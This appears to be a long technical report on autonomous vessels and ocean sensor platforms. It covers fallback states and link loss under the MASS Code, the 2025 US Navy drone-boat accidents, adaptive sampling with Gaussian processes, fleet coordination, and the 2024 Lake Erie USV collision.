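| The ship is in a degraded state | It slows down, alerts the remote operations centre (ROC) and carries on, still inside its envelope |
| The ship leaves its operational envelope | It reaches the port approach, where one pump is not enough |
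| It enters a fallback state | It anchors outside the port and waits for a repair |
| Contingency plans apply | The wind rises, the anchor drags, and the ROC calls a tug and warns nearby ships |

Depending on where the ship is, a broken pump can be anything from a nuisance to an emergency. Good planning would remove the third stage. The software has data days ahead showing that the port approach requires two pumps, so it can have the ship wait in a suitable anchorage before it reaches the limit.

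Under the Code, a ship is in an unsafe state if it is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state. The Code calls for an alert when a ship needs to enter a fallback state, and another if it cannot. The second alert is more urgent because it means the planned response has failed.

The Code is not quite consistent about these terms. Its system design chapter uses "fallback state" for running at reduced performance after a failure, but the operations chapter would usually call this a "degraded state". The distinction affects who has to respond and how fast, so a ship's own documents should follow the operations chapter's stricter wording.

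Fallback logic helps little if the people in charge can treat a vessel's operating limits as optional. CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for safety incidents, described a USV whose operators extended a job beyond the vessel's planned limits despite known weather risks. The USV capsized in busy water on its way back to port. CHIRP warned of commercial pressure in such decisions and of unclear authority over when to launch and recover a vessel.

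### Stopping, holding, anchoring, continuing or returning

A machine on land can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a stopped ship drifts with the wind and current, and other ships still have to avoid it.

| Fallback | What must still work | Where it is reasonable | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Lights and a radio warning | Open water with little traffic | Upwind of a shore, in a shipping lane, or in high waves that roll a ship lying side-on |
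| Hold position | Power, thrusters and a true position | Sheltered water with room to spare | Strong wind or current, a busy channel, or false satellite positions |
| Anchor | The anchor release, in shallow enough water | A known anchorage with a firm seabed | Deep water, rock, a fairway, or above cables and pipelines |
| Continue | Propulsion, steering, lookout and collision avoidance | A clear route after losing only the link | Towards a port or narrow water that needs a human decision |
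| Return | The same, plus enough fuel | A short route that the ship has just covered | Back into worsening weather, traffic or jamming |

The right choice depends on what has failed. If the ship has lost only its link to shore, continuing for a while may be safest. If it has lost its lookout, continuing is the worst option, but stopping is also a problem because under COLREG a ship drifting with a working engine generally still has to keep clear of others. It can show the two red lights of a vessel not under command only if exceptional circumstances leave it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. It is open to argument whether losing the lookout counts as such a circumstance, so a designer should settle the point with the flag state before the voyage.

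Under the Code, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time, depending on the risk. Holding position and returning are a poor combination, because a ship can do neither in a blackout. A better second fallback is an anchor that drops under its own weight when a battery-powered release opens.

### Two hours from the shore

Suppose a crewless ship blacks out three nautical miles off a rocky shore, and wind and current push it towards the rocks at 1.5 knots. It will strike in two hours. This leaves less time to act than it seems, because any response must start early enough to take effect before then.

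The nearest tug is 18 miles away and makes 12 knots, so it arrives 90 minutes after the call and needs another 15 to secure a line. It must be connected within 120 minutes of the blackout, so the response deadline for calling it is 15 minutes after the blackout. If the operator spends half an hour trying to restart the generators before calling, the tug will be connected 15 minutes too late.

Anchoring could still stop the ship. If it can anchor in 80 metres of water, and the seabed rises to that depth one mile from the shore, it reaches that point after 80 minutes. If the anchor then fails to hold, 40 minutes remain, which is not enough time to bring in a tug unless someone has already called one.

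If a stronger wind makes the ship drift at 2 knots, it strikes after 90 minutes. A tug would arrive in time only if the ROC had called it 15 minutes before the blackout, so only the anchor or a successful restart could save the ship. A planner could therefore keep a crewless ship further out when the wind blows towards the land. From six miles out, a ship drifting at 2 knots would take three hours to strike.

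If the engines fail, the contingency plan should have someone call a tug at once and cancel it if they restart. Owners may dislike paying for tugs they turn out not to need, so this rule should be written down before the voyage. A blackout can also cut power to the satellite terminal, the lights and the anchor release, so these need batteries. No crew is aboard to haul in a tug's line, so under the Code, the ship should have emergency towing gear that software or a remote operator can activate if there is no other way to deploy it quickly.

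### When the link drops

A ship and its ROC usually detect a lost link by exchanging a short message, often called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. Each side declares the link lost after a set number of messages in a row fail to arrive. If one message is sent each second and 5% go missing at random, an alarm set to go off after three misses in a row would give about ten false alarms a day. An alarm set to five would give one about every five or six weeks, but a ship moving at 12 knots would travel 12 metres further in the two extra seconds before it went off. Real losses come in bunches, for example when the ship rolls and its antenna loses the satellite, so designers have to set the threshold from recordings of real losses.

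A delayed link can be worse than a lost one. If the video lags by ten seconds, the operator steers by where the traffic was ten seconds earlier. Both ends should therefore timestamp every message, and the ship should reject commands that arrive too late. When capacity drops, IMO wants the most important data sent first, following priorities set in advance. Commands and alarms would presumably come before high-resolution video.

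When a ship loses communications, what it does alone depends on whether software or a remote operator was performing the function. If software was steering under supervision, the ship can still navigate, but without a supervisor. If a remote operator was steering, the ship needs onboard software that can at least steady the course, slow down and avoid other vessels, because software that only held the last rudder order would send it in circles.

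A remotely controlled ferry that loses its link might try its backup for five seconds, slow down after ten and hold position after thirty. A ship in mid-ocean could reasonably continue for hours. The Code allows each ship's requirements to vary by voyage phase and mode of operation, and calls for a fallback state "when necessary". It also requires the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure, so two satellite terminals powered through the same fuse would not comply.

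The Code is stricter when someone may have attacked the link. If communication fails after a security incident, the ship should enter a fallback state and stay there until secure communication and control return. If an intruder has compromised the ROC, a separate mechanism should cut it off, because a convincing false order is more dangerous than no order. The ship then enters a fallback state, or another control location, possibly on board, takes over.

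When the signal returns, the ship has to report its position, its speed, the traffic around it and what it did while out of contact. An operator has to understand this information before taking over, and the onboard software should keep control until then.

The Code also allows only one location to control a ship at a time. Suppose a ship meets another head-on. Operators in one centre order a turn of 20 degrees to starboard. A second centre, whose link has just come back, orders 20 degrees to port to return to the route. Each order might be sensible alone, but if the ship follows whichever arrived last, it may turn across the other vessel's bow.

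One protection is to number each period of control. If the first centre holds period 41 and loses its link, the ship can grant period 42 to the second. When the first centre reconnects and its delayed commands arrive marked 41, the ship discards them. The opposite mistake, in which the operators at each centre believe the other centre is in charge, is just as dangerous. The Code therefore requires the ROC and the ship to display where control lies, and rules out any gap in control during a transfer.

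### The accidents off California in 2025

Two accidents in US Navy tests in the summer of 2025 involved mismatches between the software, the boat controls and the operators' understanding of which mode a vessel was in or what it was doing.

On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command" that turned its engine on (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

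Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. The drone's engine was in neutral, and its autonomy software was meant to stay off until the drone was well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock. The software came on, instructed to keep 80 metres from every other object, but the drone was roped to a towboat much closer than that. The drone sped off, swerved across the towboat's bow and capsized it. It then headed back towards the captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear, and another towboat captain steered between them.

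The software may well have followed its separation rule correctly at first, but it could not satisfy the rule while its boat was tied to another, so the situation was outside any sensible ODD. One mistaken message released the lock that should have kept the software off, and the person in most danger had no way to stop the engine.

Afterwards the programme added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made them display their mode prominently. The button is a sound remedy because a remote message cannot operate it, although a tired crew could forget to press it. The MASS Code, which does not apply to naval craft, similarly guards against remote starts while authorised people are operating or servicing machinery on board, but read literally it would not have protected a captain in a separate boat.

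In the second accident, in July, one drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another struck its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) carried the investigation by Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed. Reuters did not report whether the moving boat had detected the stalled one, so the failure could have been in its lookout, its collision avoidance or the commands it was following.

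An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents combined software failures with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Manson's account of the first accident fits that description. One company had built the boat and L3Harris had built the autonomy software. L3Harris said that the operator who sent the message was not its employee. When work is divided this way, each supplier can test its own part thoroughly without anyone testing what happens when a dockside operator sends the wrong message to a boat under tow.

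## Ocean sensor platforms: deciding where and when to measure

Losing the link to shore is a fault on a ship, but a float, glider or underwater vehicle loses contact on every dive, so software has to control its measurements until it surfaces again.

### Why a submerged platform has to decide alone

A submerged platform cannot use radio, so it has neither a satellite link nor GPS. Sound travels further through water, but Zhang, Ryan and colleagues (2021) explain in *A system of coordinated autonomous robots for Lagrangian studies of microbes* that acoustic links use a lot of energy, carry little data and usually reach only several kilometres with commercial modems. A modem sending 5,000 bits a second would need about 27 minutes to send a one-megabyte image.

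Most platforms therefore report only at the surface. *Coordinated Control of an Underwater Glider Fleet* (Leonard, Paley and colleagues, 2010) describes gliders that surfaced about every three hours. At 0.3 metres per second, a glider travels about three kilometres in that time. It estimates its underwater position from its pitch and vertical speed, with an error of 10 to 20% of the distance travelled, so it may surface several hundred metres from its estimated position.

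The ocean can also change faster than people can send new instructions. Zhang's team studied a layer of phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae) about 100 metres down. The layer was 9 to 16 metres thick on average, but it could move up or down by as much as 36 metres in four hours. If a scientist had set a fixed depth when the vehicle surfaced, it could have spent most of its next dive outside the layer.

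### From a preset cycle to a plan that changes

A typical float in Argo, the international programme that keeps thousands of floats in the ocean, repeats a ten-day cycle. It sinks to 1,000 metres and drifts for about nine days, then sinks to 2,000 metres and measures temperature and salinity on the way up. At the surface it transmits its data and starts the same cycle again, regardless of the readings.

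| Platform | What people set beforehand | What the software changes during a dive |
|---|---|---|
| Float on a preset cycle | Drift depth, profile depth, interval | Buoyancy, to reach the set depths |
| Glider following waypoints | Waypoints, dive depth, sensor settings | Buoyancy and heading, to reach the next waypoint |
| Adaptive vehicle | Goal, search area, limits | Depth, route or sampling times, in response to its readings |

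A preset cycle works well for measuring basin-wide ocean temperature, which changes slowly and over long distances. Adaptive sampling is more useful when the target is small or moving, or when the vehicle can take only a few water samples.

### Keeping a map of what is uncertain

Adaptive sampling usually works in a loop:

1. The software holds a map with an estimate and an uncertainty for every cell. The first version may come from an ocean model, a satellite image or an earlier survey.
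2. It scores each measurement the vehicle could make next by how much information it should add.
3. It subtracts the costs of travel and energy, and excludes any option that breaks a limit.
4. The vehicle goes to the best-scoring site and measures.
5. The software updates the map and repeats the process.

The map is often a Gaussian process. This statistical model treats the unknown values at all the sites as jointly following a bell curve, with nearby sites more strongly correlated than distant ones. A measurement at site A then also reduces the uncertainty at a second site, B:

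new variance at B = old variance at B − (covariance of A and B)² / (old variance at A + noise variance)

Suppose the variance is 1 at both sites, the correlation between them is 0.8 and the sensor's noise variance is 0.1. Because both variances are 1, the covariance is also 0.8. A measurement at A reduces the variance there to 0.09. It also reduces the variance at B to 1 − 0.64/1.1, or 0.42, although the vehicle has never been there.

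The estimates change too. If the map gave 2 milligrams of chlorophyll per cubic metre at both sites and the vehicle measures 3 at A, the estimate at B rises by 0.8/1.1 of the difference, to 2.73. Scientists use chlorophyll, the green pigment in phytoplankton, to estimate how much phytoplankton there is.

Before the vehicle sets off, the software can calculate how much a measurement would reduce the uncertainty, because the variance formula does not include the measured value.

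The choice of where and when to measure depends heavily on the assumed correlation between measurements. *Multi-Step Gaussian Process Propagation for Adaptive Path Planning* (Beaudin, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2026) uses a chlorophyll model in which sites 400 metres apart have a correlation of 0.8. In the model that Leonard's team used off California, the correlation is 0.8 between sites almost five kilometres apart, or between measurements taken about 12 hours apart at the same site. A planner that uses the wrong correlation distance will either place measurements too close together or leave gaps where it underestimates the uncertainty.

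### Choosing the next measurement

What counts as information depends on the question. Beaudin's team wanted to find algal blooms, which they defined as water with chlorophyll above a threshold. For each cell, the software calculates the chance that the map puts it on the wrong side:

chance of error = Φ(−|estimate − threshold| / standard deviation)

Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the estimate is 0.5 above the threshold and the variance is 1, the chance of error is 31%. Cutting the variance to 0.42 lowers it to 22%. If the estimate is 2 above the threshold, the chance is already only 2%, so cutting the variance gains little. This score therefore sends the vehicle to the uncertain edges of a bloom rather than its obvious centre.

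The sum of these chances over all 1,024 cells is the expected number of wrongly classified cells. In the team's simulation, each kilometre of travel carried the same penalty as one such cell, and the route through the next five waypoints could be at most 6.16 kilometres long. The table applies these settings to hypothetical single measurements.

| Candidate | Expected reduction in wrong cells | Distance | Score |
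|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the bloom | 0.3 | 0.2 km | 0.1 |
| Near edge | 1.5 | 0.5 km | 1.0 |
| Far edge | 4.0 | 2 km | 2.0 |
| Another bloom | 9.0 | 7 km | Excluded |

A "greedy" planner chooses only the next site. Beaudin's planner chose five waypoints together, so it could account for overlap between their measurements. In the two-site example, measuring at B would cut the variance there by 0.91 if B came first, but by only 0.34 after a measurement at A.

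In simulation, the look-ahead planner classified the largest area correctly, but its total error was only slightly lower than that of a version that set its whole route in advance. Beaudin and colleagues explained that their starting map was already close to the truth, so new readings changed it little. Adapting the route would probably help more if the starting map were poor.

The team also tested the planner at sea in September 2025 on a boat propelled mainly by waves, in an area with strong tides and wind. A computer ashore calculated the waypoints, with extra penalties for strong currents and unfavourable wind, and sent them to the boat. The look-ahead planner reduced the estimated error more than a greedy planner did. But the greedy planner had less time and the sea changed between runs, so the results are not directly comparable, as Beaudin and colleagues acknowledged. The trial shows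 that the look-ahead planner can direct a real boat, but gives little indication of how much better it is than the greedy one.

The calculation took about five seconds, and the boat needed an average of at least 17 minutes between waypoints when it used its full distance allowance, so computing time is not an obstacle. A surface boat can rely on a computer ashore for planning, but a submerged vehicle has to carry the planner or follow an old plan.

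### Budgeting energy

Distance is only a rough guide to energy use, because the energy used per kilometre also depends on speed. Suppose an underwater vehicle's motor draws 40 watts at 1 metre per second, and its computer and sensors draw another 20. Motor power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so at half the speed the motor draws 5 watts, but the computer and sensors run for twice as long per kilometre.

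| Speed through the water | Energy per km in still water | Energy per km against a current of 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 13.9 Wh | 34.7 Wh |
| 1 m/s | 16.7 Wh | 23.8 Wh |

Going slowly saves energy in still water but wastes it against the current, where the slower vehicle takes 83 minutes to cover a kilometre.

The planner also has to keep enough energy for the trip to the recovery point. Suppose the vehicle is 10 kilometres away with 420 watt-hours left, and the team wants 200 in reserve for waiting and transmitting at the surface. That leaves 220 for sampling and the trip. In still water at 1 metre per second, the trip takes 167 watt-hours, which leaves 53 for about three more kilometres of sampling. If an opposing current raises the trip to 238 watt-hours, the vehicle should already have turned back.

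Some planners cap the distance a vehicle can travel. *A Unified Experimental Architecture for Informative Path Planning* (2026) describes a water-quality trial in which a surface vehicle could travel at most 925 metres per mission to limit its energy use. After each measurement of the water's conductivity, a server updated the map and sent the vehicle a new waypoint. A distance cap is reasonable in calm water, but in the example above the current raises the energy used per kilometre by at least 43%.

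Currents can also push a vehicle off its planned route. *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) reports a trial off Barbados in which a laptop at the surface planned a depth-mapping route from 490 earlier samples. The underwater vehicle deviated noticeably from the route, partly because of strong currents and partly because the planning method did not account for how the vehicle could turn.

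### Keeping a fleet's measurements apart

Several gliders reduce uncertainty most when they stay spread out. In a 2003 experiment in Monterey Bay, strong currents pushed gliders together, so their measurements overlapped. In August 2006, Leonard's team tried to keep ten gliders spread out in a 22 by 40 kilometre area just north-west of the bay. Six looped around tracks in the interior while four patrolled the boundary.

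A computer at Princeton University coordinated the six gliders. Each time one surfaced, the software predicted where and when the gliders would next surface and calculated new waypoints for all of them. Each glider's course depended on its neighbours' positions. A glider slowed by a current could cut inside the track to catch up, while the one behind went wide to avoid overtaking it.

This system ran for 24 days, during which the six gliders covered 3,270 kilometres and collected 10,619 profiles, each a set of readings from one descent or ascent. Currents were the main difficulty because about 10% of those measured were faster than the gliders' expected speed of 0.32 metres per second. Five gliders were under control in early August when a strong northward current nearly stopped four of them. The team reversed the direction of travel, after which one pair regained its spacing but another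 needed a further change of pattern.

The software used 14 patterns, and people decided when to change them. Scientists at different institutions viewed forecasts and maps of the remaining uncertainty in an online control room, where they discussed the options and voted. They were on the loop, because the gliders did not need approval for each waypoint. An experienced pilot adjusted the times at which the four boundary gliders turned back, because the ocean models had failed to predict the currents that mattered most there.

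Mapping uncertainty rose when the gliders stalled or bunched together and fell once they regained their spacing, which supports the case for coordination. But Leonard and colleagues calculated this uncertainty from assumed correlations and the times and places of the measurements, and did not test the map against the real ocean. They also did not run an uncoordinated fleet at the same time for comparison. The experiment is strong evidence that software can keep gliders coordinated for weeks, but weaker evidence that coordination made the map more accurate.

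### Finding and following a hidden layer

The simplest adaptive rule is a threshold trigger, such as taking a water sample whenever chlorophyll exceeds 2 milligrams per cubic metre. If the threshold is too low, the vehicle may fill all its containers in the first patch, and if it is too high, the vehicle may return with none filled. A noisy sensor can also set off the trigger by mistake. Designers can require several high readings in a row, set a minimum time between samples and reserve some containers for later.

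An underwater vehicle needs more than a threshold to follow a layer of phytoplankton. *Towards Adaptive Robotic Sampling of Phytoplankton in the Coastal Ocean* (Fossum, Fragoso and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-stage method tested off the Norwegian island of Runde in June 2017. The vehicle first travelled around the sides of a box 700 or 900 metres across, moving up and down between the surface and 50 metres and recording the depth with the most chlorophyll on each descent and ascent. Its onboard computer then used a Gaussian process to estimate the depth of this peak throughout the box, and the vehicle crossed the interior at those depths.

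The three surveys took between about 90 minutes and two hours each. In the two that the team analysed in detail, chlorophyll readings were higher in the second stage. Some of that difference is to be expected, because the first stage included deep water with little chlorophyll and the second stayed mostly between 20 and 30 metres. Water samples that a ship took nearby are better evidence, and they also showed a peak at about that depth, though a much weaker one. The team did not run a preset survey of the same box, so the gain from adapting is unknown.

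The rule for finding the chlorophyll peak could also pick the wrong depth. If the two highest readings were at least 10 metres apart in depth, the software averaged their depths, giving 70% of the weight to the higher reading. With the stronger layer at 10 metres and another at 30 metres, it could choose 16 metres, where there might be little chlorophyll.

Zhang's team followed a deeper layer north of Hawaii in March and April 2018. Satellites cannot detect this layer, so the vehicle had to find it for itself:

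1. It dived to 260 metres and recorded the temperature at which the chlorophyll signal peaked.
2. It rose until it reached water at that temperature.
3. It kept adjusting its depth to stay at that temperature while drifting with the current.

The method uses temperature because the layer tends to follow water of constant density, which in that area depends mainly on temperature. The vehicle circled within about 10 metres to stay with the drifting algae. A second underwater vehicle measured the water around it, and a surface vehicle tracked it by sound and relayed its position to scientists on a ship.

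Over two deployments, the sampler collected 64 samples from the layer. The vehicle stayed within 0.15 °C of its target temperature 98.4% of the time. This shows good depth control, but the vehicle may still have left the layer at times, since the chlorophyll peak could move into warmer or cooler water. The second vehicle's measurements, which are a better test, mostly placed the sampling vehicle inside the layer. There was an apparent exception early on, when the two vehicles had drifted apart because the acoustic tracking was unsteady.

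Genetic material in the samples was preserved about as well as in those that the ship's crew froze immediately. The amount of genetic material decreased from the first deployment to the second as the surrounding eddy weakened, consistent with a 43% drop in chlorophyll pigments.

### Planners that run a whole mission

A vehicle that has to search, sample and return on time needs software to put these tasks in order. T-REX, which researchers at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) introduced in 2008, does this on board. According to Rajan, Py and Barreiro, it makes a plan from high-level directives instead of following a fixed script, then carries out the plan and monitors for anomalies.

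| Method | What it is given | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold trigger | A reading and a limit | A command to take a sample |
| Peak tracker | Readings at different depths | A depth or temperature to hold |
| Information planner | A map with uncertainty, costs and limits | The next waypoints |
| T-REX | Goals and a model of what the vehicle can do | A sequence of actions, revised during the mission |

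*A Deliberative Architecture for AUV Control* (McGann, Py and colleagues) describes T-REX as a set of control loops running at the same time. Each loop has its own limits on how far ahead it plans and how long it may spend planning, so one can plan hours of work while another reacts within seconds. *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (McGann, Py and colleagues, 2008) describes software added to T-REX that estimates the state of the surrounding water from uncertain readings, so that the vehicle could sample more precisely within a feature.

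Suppose scientists ask for two water samples from a plume and a survey of its edge, with the vehicle back at the surface by 16:00. If finding the plume takes an hour longer than planned, a vehicle following a fixed script would either surface late or leave the remaining steps undone. A vehicle with planning software can shorten the survey and still take both samples, provided that someone has given the samples higher priority.

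*Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) notes that there have been few successful long deployments of autonomous gliders. Its planner simulates many possible outcomes of each choice because a glider's surfacing position cannot be predicted exactly.

### How adaptive sampling can spoil the data

A vehicle that seeks out high readings gives an average that is too high. Suppose chlorophyll is 1 milligram per cubic metre across 90% of an area and 5 in a patch covering the rest. The true average is 1.4. If the vehicle takes half its measurements in the patch, their average is 3. Scientists can correct this by weighting each measurement by the area it represents, which gives 1.4, but only if the vehicle has taken enough measurements outside the patch.

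A Gaussian-process map partly corrects for crowding by giving each measurement less weight when others are close by. But if scientists estimate the correlation distance from data gathered mostly inside patches, it may be wrong elsewhere. Uneven sampling also affects the models that guide the vehicles. *A comprehensive examination of the current AI landscape in ocean sciences* (Fitzsimmons, 2026) lists sparse and biased observations among the main challenges for machine learning in the field, along with bias in how researchers validate their models. If scientists use a model to help choose measurements, they should test it on measurements chosen without it.

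Sensor faults can be worse, because the vehicle may search for more of the same false signal. In the two-site example, a reading at A that is 5 milligrams too high raises the estimate at B by 3.6 milligrams. The variance at B still falls to 0.42, so the map becomes less accurate even as its estimated uncertainty falls. If the sensor has drifted because algae are growing on it, further measurements will seem to confirm the false patch.

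Strong sunlight can distort chlorophyll readings even when the sensor works properly. The sensor shines light on algae and measures their glow, but algae near the surface glow less in strong sunlight. A vehicle tracking the chlorophyll peak could then follow a deeper one that appears only because the readings above it are too low. Fossum and colleagues checked for this using the ship's water samples, found a real peak, and suggested that cloud had limited the effect. A vehicle working alone needs other checks, such as a second type of sensor or a rule against changing route for one unusual reading until another pass confirms it.

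Adaptive surveys also mix changes over time with differences between places. The first stage off Runde took about 40 minutes. In that time, a current of 0.2 metres per second would move the water 480 metres, more than halfway across the smaller box. Fossum's team kept the boxes under a kilometre across to limit this error.

Comparisons over many years need measurements at the same places and times of year. Monitoring an offshore wind farm, for example, depends on comparing the water and wildlife before and after construction. If robotic vehicles went wherever the signal was strongest each year, a change in their routes could look like an effect of the turbines. *Innovative MBARI technology offers a bold new vision for monitoring ocean health* (Nava, 2026) reports that MBARI recently used a fleet of robots to refine its tools for such monitoring.

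The usual remedy is to keep part of the survey fixed. A team might use 70% of the vehicle's energy to survey the same lines every year and let the software choose how to use the rest. Zhang and colleagues let software choose the depth but used a timer to trigger most samples, usually every three hours, so that they could study daily cycles. The vehicle should also log why it took each measurement, which options it rejected and which software version it was running. Otherwise, later users cannot tell planned measurements from those taken because the vehicle was seeking high readings.

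### What scientists still decide

The software can calculate the most informative route only after people have defined which information is most valuable. With the same vehicle and the same map, it would calculate different routes for different goals. A team that wants the average chlorophyll in a bay needs even coverage, one that wants to find the edge of a bloom should concentrate on areas where the boundary is uncertain, and one studying the algae themselves may want to stay in the densest patch.

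People also have to choose the penalty for travel. In the table of candidate measurements, the far edge of the bloom scores best when each kilometre lowers the score as much as one wrongly classified cell. Doubling the penalty puts the near edge ahead, 0.5 to 0. People must also set the energy reserve, the permitted area and depth, and how much of the survey to keep fixed. They should test these choices in simulation before the vehicle leaves, because the software will apply whatever penalty it is given, even a badly chosen one.

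New questions can also come up during a mission. In Monterey Bay, the scientists suspected that cold water was rising over the head of an underwater canyon, so they split some of the gliders' tracks to take more measurements there. The software's uncertainty score gave every part of the area equal weight, so it could not have led to that change.

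## Controlling deployed sensor platforms: station-keeping, retasking and traffic

Once a team has chosen where to measure, each platform has to get there, stay there, receive new instructions when plans change and return, all among boats whose crews may not know it is there.

### What software may do unasked

Operators differ in how much they leave to software, but the division below is common.

| Task | What software often does unasked | What usually waits for a person |
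|---|---|---|
| Hold a position | Runs the motor when the platform drifts out of a set circle | Choosing the circle and judging the traffic around it |
| Change waypoints | Reorders or skips waypoints inside an approved area | Leaving that area or crossing a shipping lane |
| Switch sensors | Turns scientific instruments on and off to save power | Turning off the lookout cameras |
| Cue another platform | Sends a second platform to measure a plume again | Sending one towards a vessel or a person |
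| Recall | Ends the mission after a leak or when the battery is low | Ending it early for weather or a new priority |
| Recover | Goes to the meeting point and reports its position | Bringing a boat alongside and lifting the platform out |

Holding a position needs only simple software. It compares the platform's satellite position with the centre of a circle, leaves the motor off while the platform is inside the circle and steers it back once it has drifted out. If the circle has a radius of 46 metres and the platform drifts at 0.3 metres per second, it takes about two and a half minutes to drift from the centre to the edge. A larger circle reduces motor starts but spreads the measurements out. The platform cannot hold its position in a current faster than its top speed, and the software should alert someone before the motor drains the battery. A glider can stay roughly in place by diving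 around a point. A float can only change depth, which may put it in a different current.

None of this involves other vessels, so a hold mode works the same way on an empty lake as it does across the mouth of a marina.

New waypoints need more checking because they may arrive late. If a glider surfaces at 16:00 and receives an order to reach a site by 15:00, its software should reject the order and report back. It should also check that the new site is inside the permitted area and that the glider will have enough energy left to reach the recovery point. In the Monterey Bay experiment, software sent the gliders new waypoints without human approval.

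Sending one platform to investigate another's detection works best when it is done quickly. Suppose a surface vessel finds a patch of oil that could be moving in any direction at up to one knot. After an hour, the patch could be anywhere in an area of about 3 square nautical miles, and after three hours, about 28. Waiting for a person to approve the diversion can therefore require far more searching than a false alarm would. The case for diverting without approval is weaker when the target is a vessel, because its crew may react to being followed.

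A platform has to be able to return without a communications link, since losing the link may be the reason for the recall. People therefore need to approve the return route before the mission, or the platform may take the shortest way back through a ferry lane.

### Dividing sites among several platforms

With several platforms and several sites, the software has to decide which goes where. If each platform takes one site, this is an assignment problem, in which the aim is to find the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost. Here the cost is hours of travel and work:

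| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 2 h | 3 h |
| Platform B | 3 h | 9 h |

The fastest single pairing is A with site 1, at 2 hours. Choosing it first leaves B with site 2, which takes 9 hours, for a total of 11. Sending A to site 2 and B to site 1 takes 3 hours each, for a total of 6.

With two platforms, the software can try both matchings. With ten there are 3,628,800, but the Hungarian method, published in 1955, finds the best one without trying them all. Every complete matching uses exactly one number from each row and each column, so subtracting the same amount from a whole row or column lowers every total equally and leaves the best matching unchanged. Subtracting 2 from A's row and 3 from B's leaves (0, 1) and (0, 6). Subtracting 1 from the second column then leaves (0, 0) and (0, 5). A at site 2 and B at site 1 now both have entries of zero, and since no entry is negative,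 no matching can have a lower total. The amounts subtracted add up to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, the total found above. Larger tables usually need further rounds of adjustment.

A team may want to use the least total platform time or to finish as early as possible, and these aims can favor different matchings. If one matching takes two platforms 1 and 8 hours and another takes them 5 hours each, the first uses less platform time but the second finishes three hours sooner. People have to choose between these aims before the software can calculate the best matching.

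A central computer needs every platform's position, battery level and local currents to fill in the table. When links are poor, each platform can calculate its own times and bid in an auction by sending only a site number and a price. The platform chooses the site with the lowest sum of time and price. It then raises that site's price by the difference between the lowest and second-lowest sums, plus a small fixed step, here 0.1 hours.

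1. Prices start at zero. A prefers site 1 by one hour, so it bids the price up to 1.1.
2. For B, site 1 now costs 3 + 1.1 = 4.1, against 9 for site 2. It outbids A and raises the price of site 1 by 4.9 + 0.1, to 6.1.
3. For A, site 1 now costs 2 + 6.1 = 8.1, against 3 for site 2. It takes site 2, and the auction ends.

The result is again 6 hours. The total from this kind of auction is always within the number of platforms times the step (here 0.2 hours) of the best possible total. A simpler auction that permanently awarded site 1 to the fastest platform would again give the worse total of 11 hours.

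Lost messages can still lead to a bad assignment. If B's bid never reaches A, both platforms go to site 1 and neither goes to site 2. Designers can have platforms repeat their bids, pass on the highest bid they have received and treat a win as provisional for a set time. These measures help when the link is intermittent, but not when the vehicles are submerged and out of contact for hours. In that case, it is better to settle the assignment before they dive.

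Reassigning platforms too readily also wastes time. If a shift in the current makes a different assignment 10 minutes faster, the platforms may turn round and then turn back when the current shifts again. Reassigning them only when it saves at least, say, half an hour prevents this.

### The Lake Erie collision

On 10 August 2024, the Great Lakes Environmental Research Laboratory, part of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), was operating a small USV to collect water samples on Lake Erie, about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The USV was a SeaTrac SP-48, a low fibreglass craft 4.8 metres long (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*).

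The remote pilot, who was working from home, had put the USV in "adapted hold" mode, in which it returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted beyond a radius of 150 feet (46 metres). The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the navigation cameras and video recording were off.

At about 19:12, an hour before sunset, a 45-foot motor yacht ran into the USV at about 20 knots. The yacht heeled sharply and threw its operator to the deck. The operator got up, pulled back both throttles and called a towing service. The USV had jammed in the starboard propeller pod, and NOAA (2024) recorded that the two vessels came ashore still joined, with no pollution observed. The operator had minor injuries. Repairing the yacht would cost an estimated $100,000, and the USV, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

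The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported on 27 October 2026 that the yacht's operator had little chance of seeing the USV. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves, and the fibreglass probably returned little radar energy. Schuler (2026) noted in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the USV also had no audible means of warning approaching boats.

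The Maritime Executive states that AIS would have revealed the USV's position, while Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the recreational boats typical of the area were unlikely to detect the USV by radar or AIS. Both can be true if the USV was transmitting AIS signals and few boats nearby were equipped to receive them. The yacht, whose operator had six decades of boating experience, was using neither AIS nor radar, and the regulations did not require a vessel of its size to do so.

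The MASS Code does not cover a research boat this small, but its way of recording functions and agents shows where the arrangement failed.

| Function | Who or what performed it | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Holding position | Software | Remote pilot, passively |
| Lookout | Nobody | None |
| Avoiding collisions | Nobody | None |

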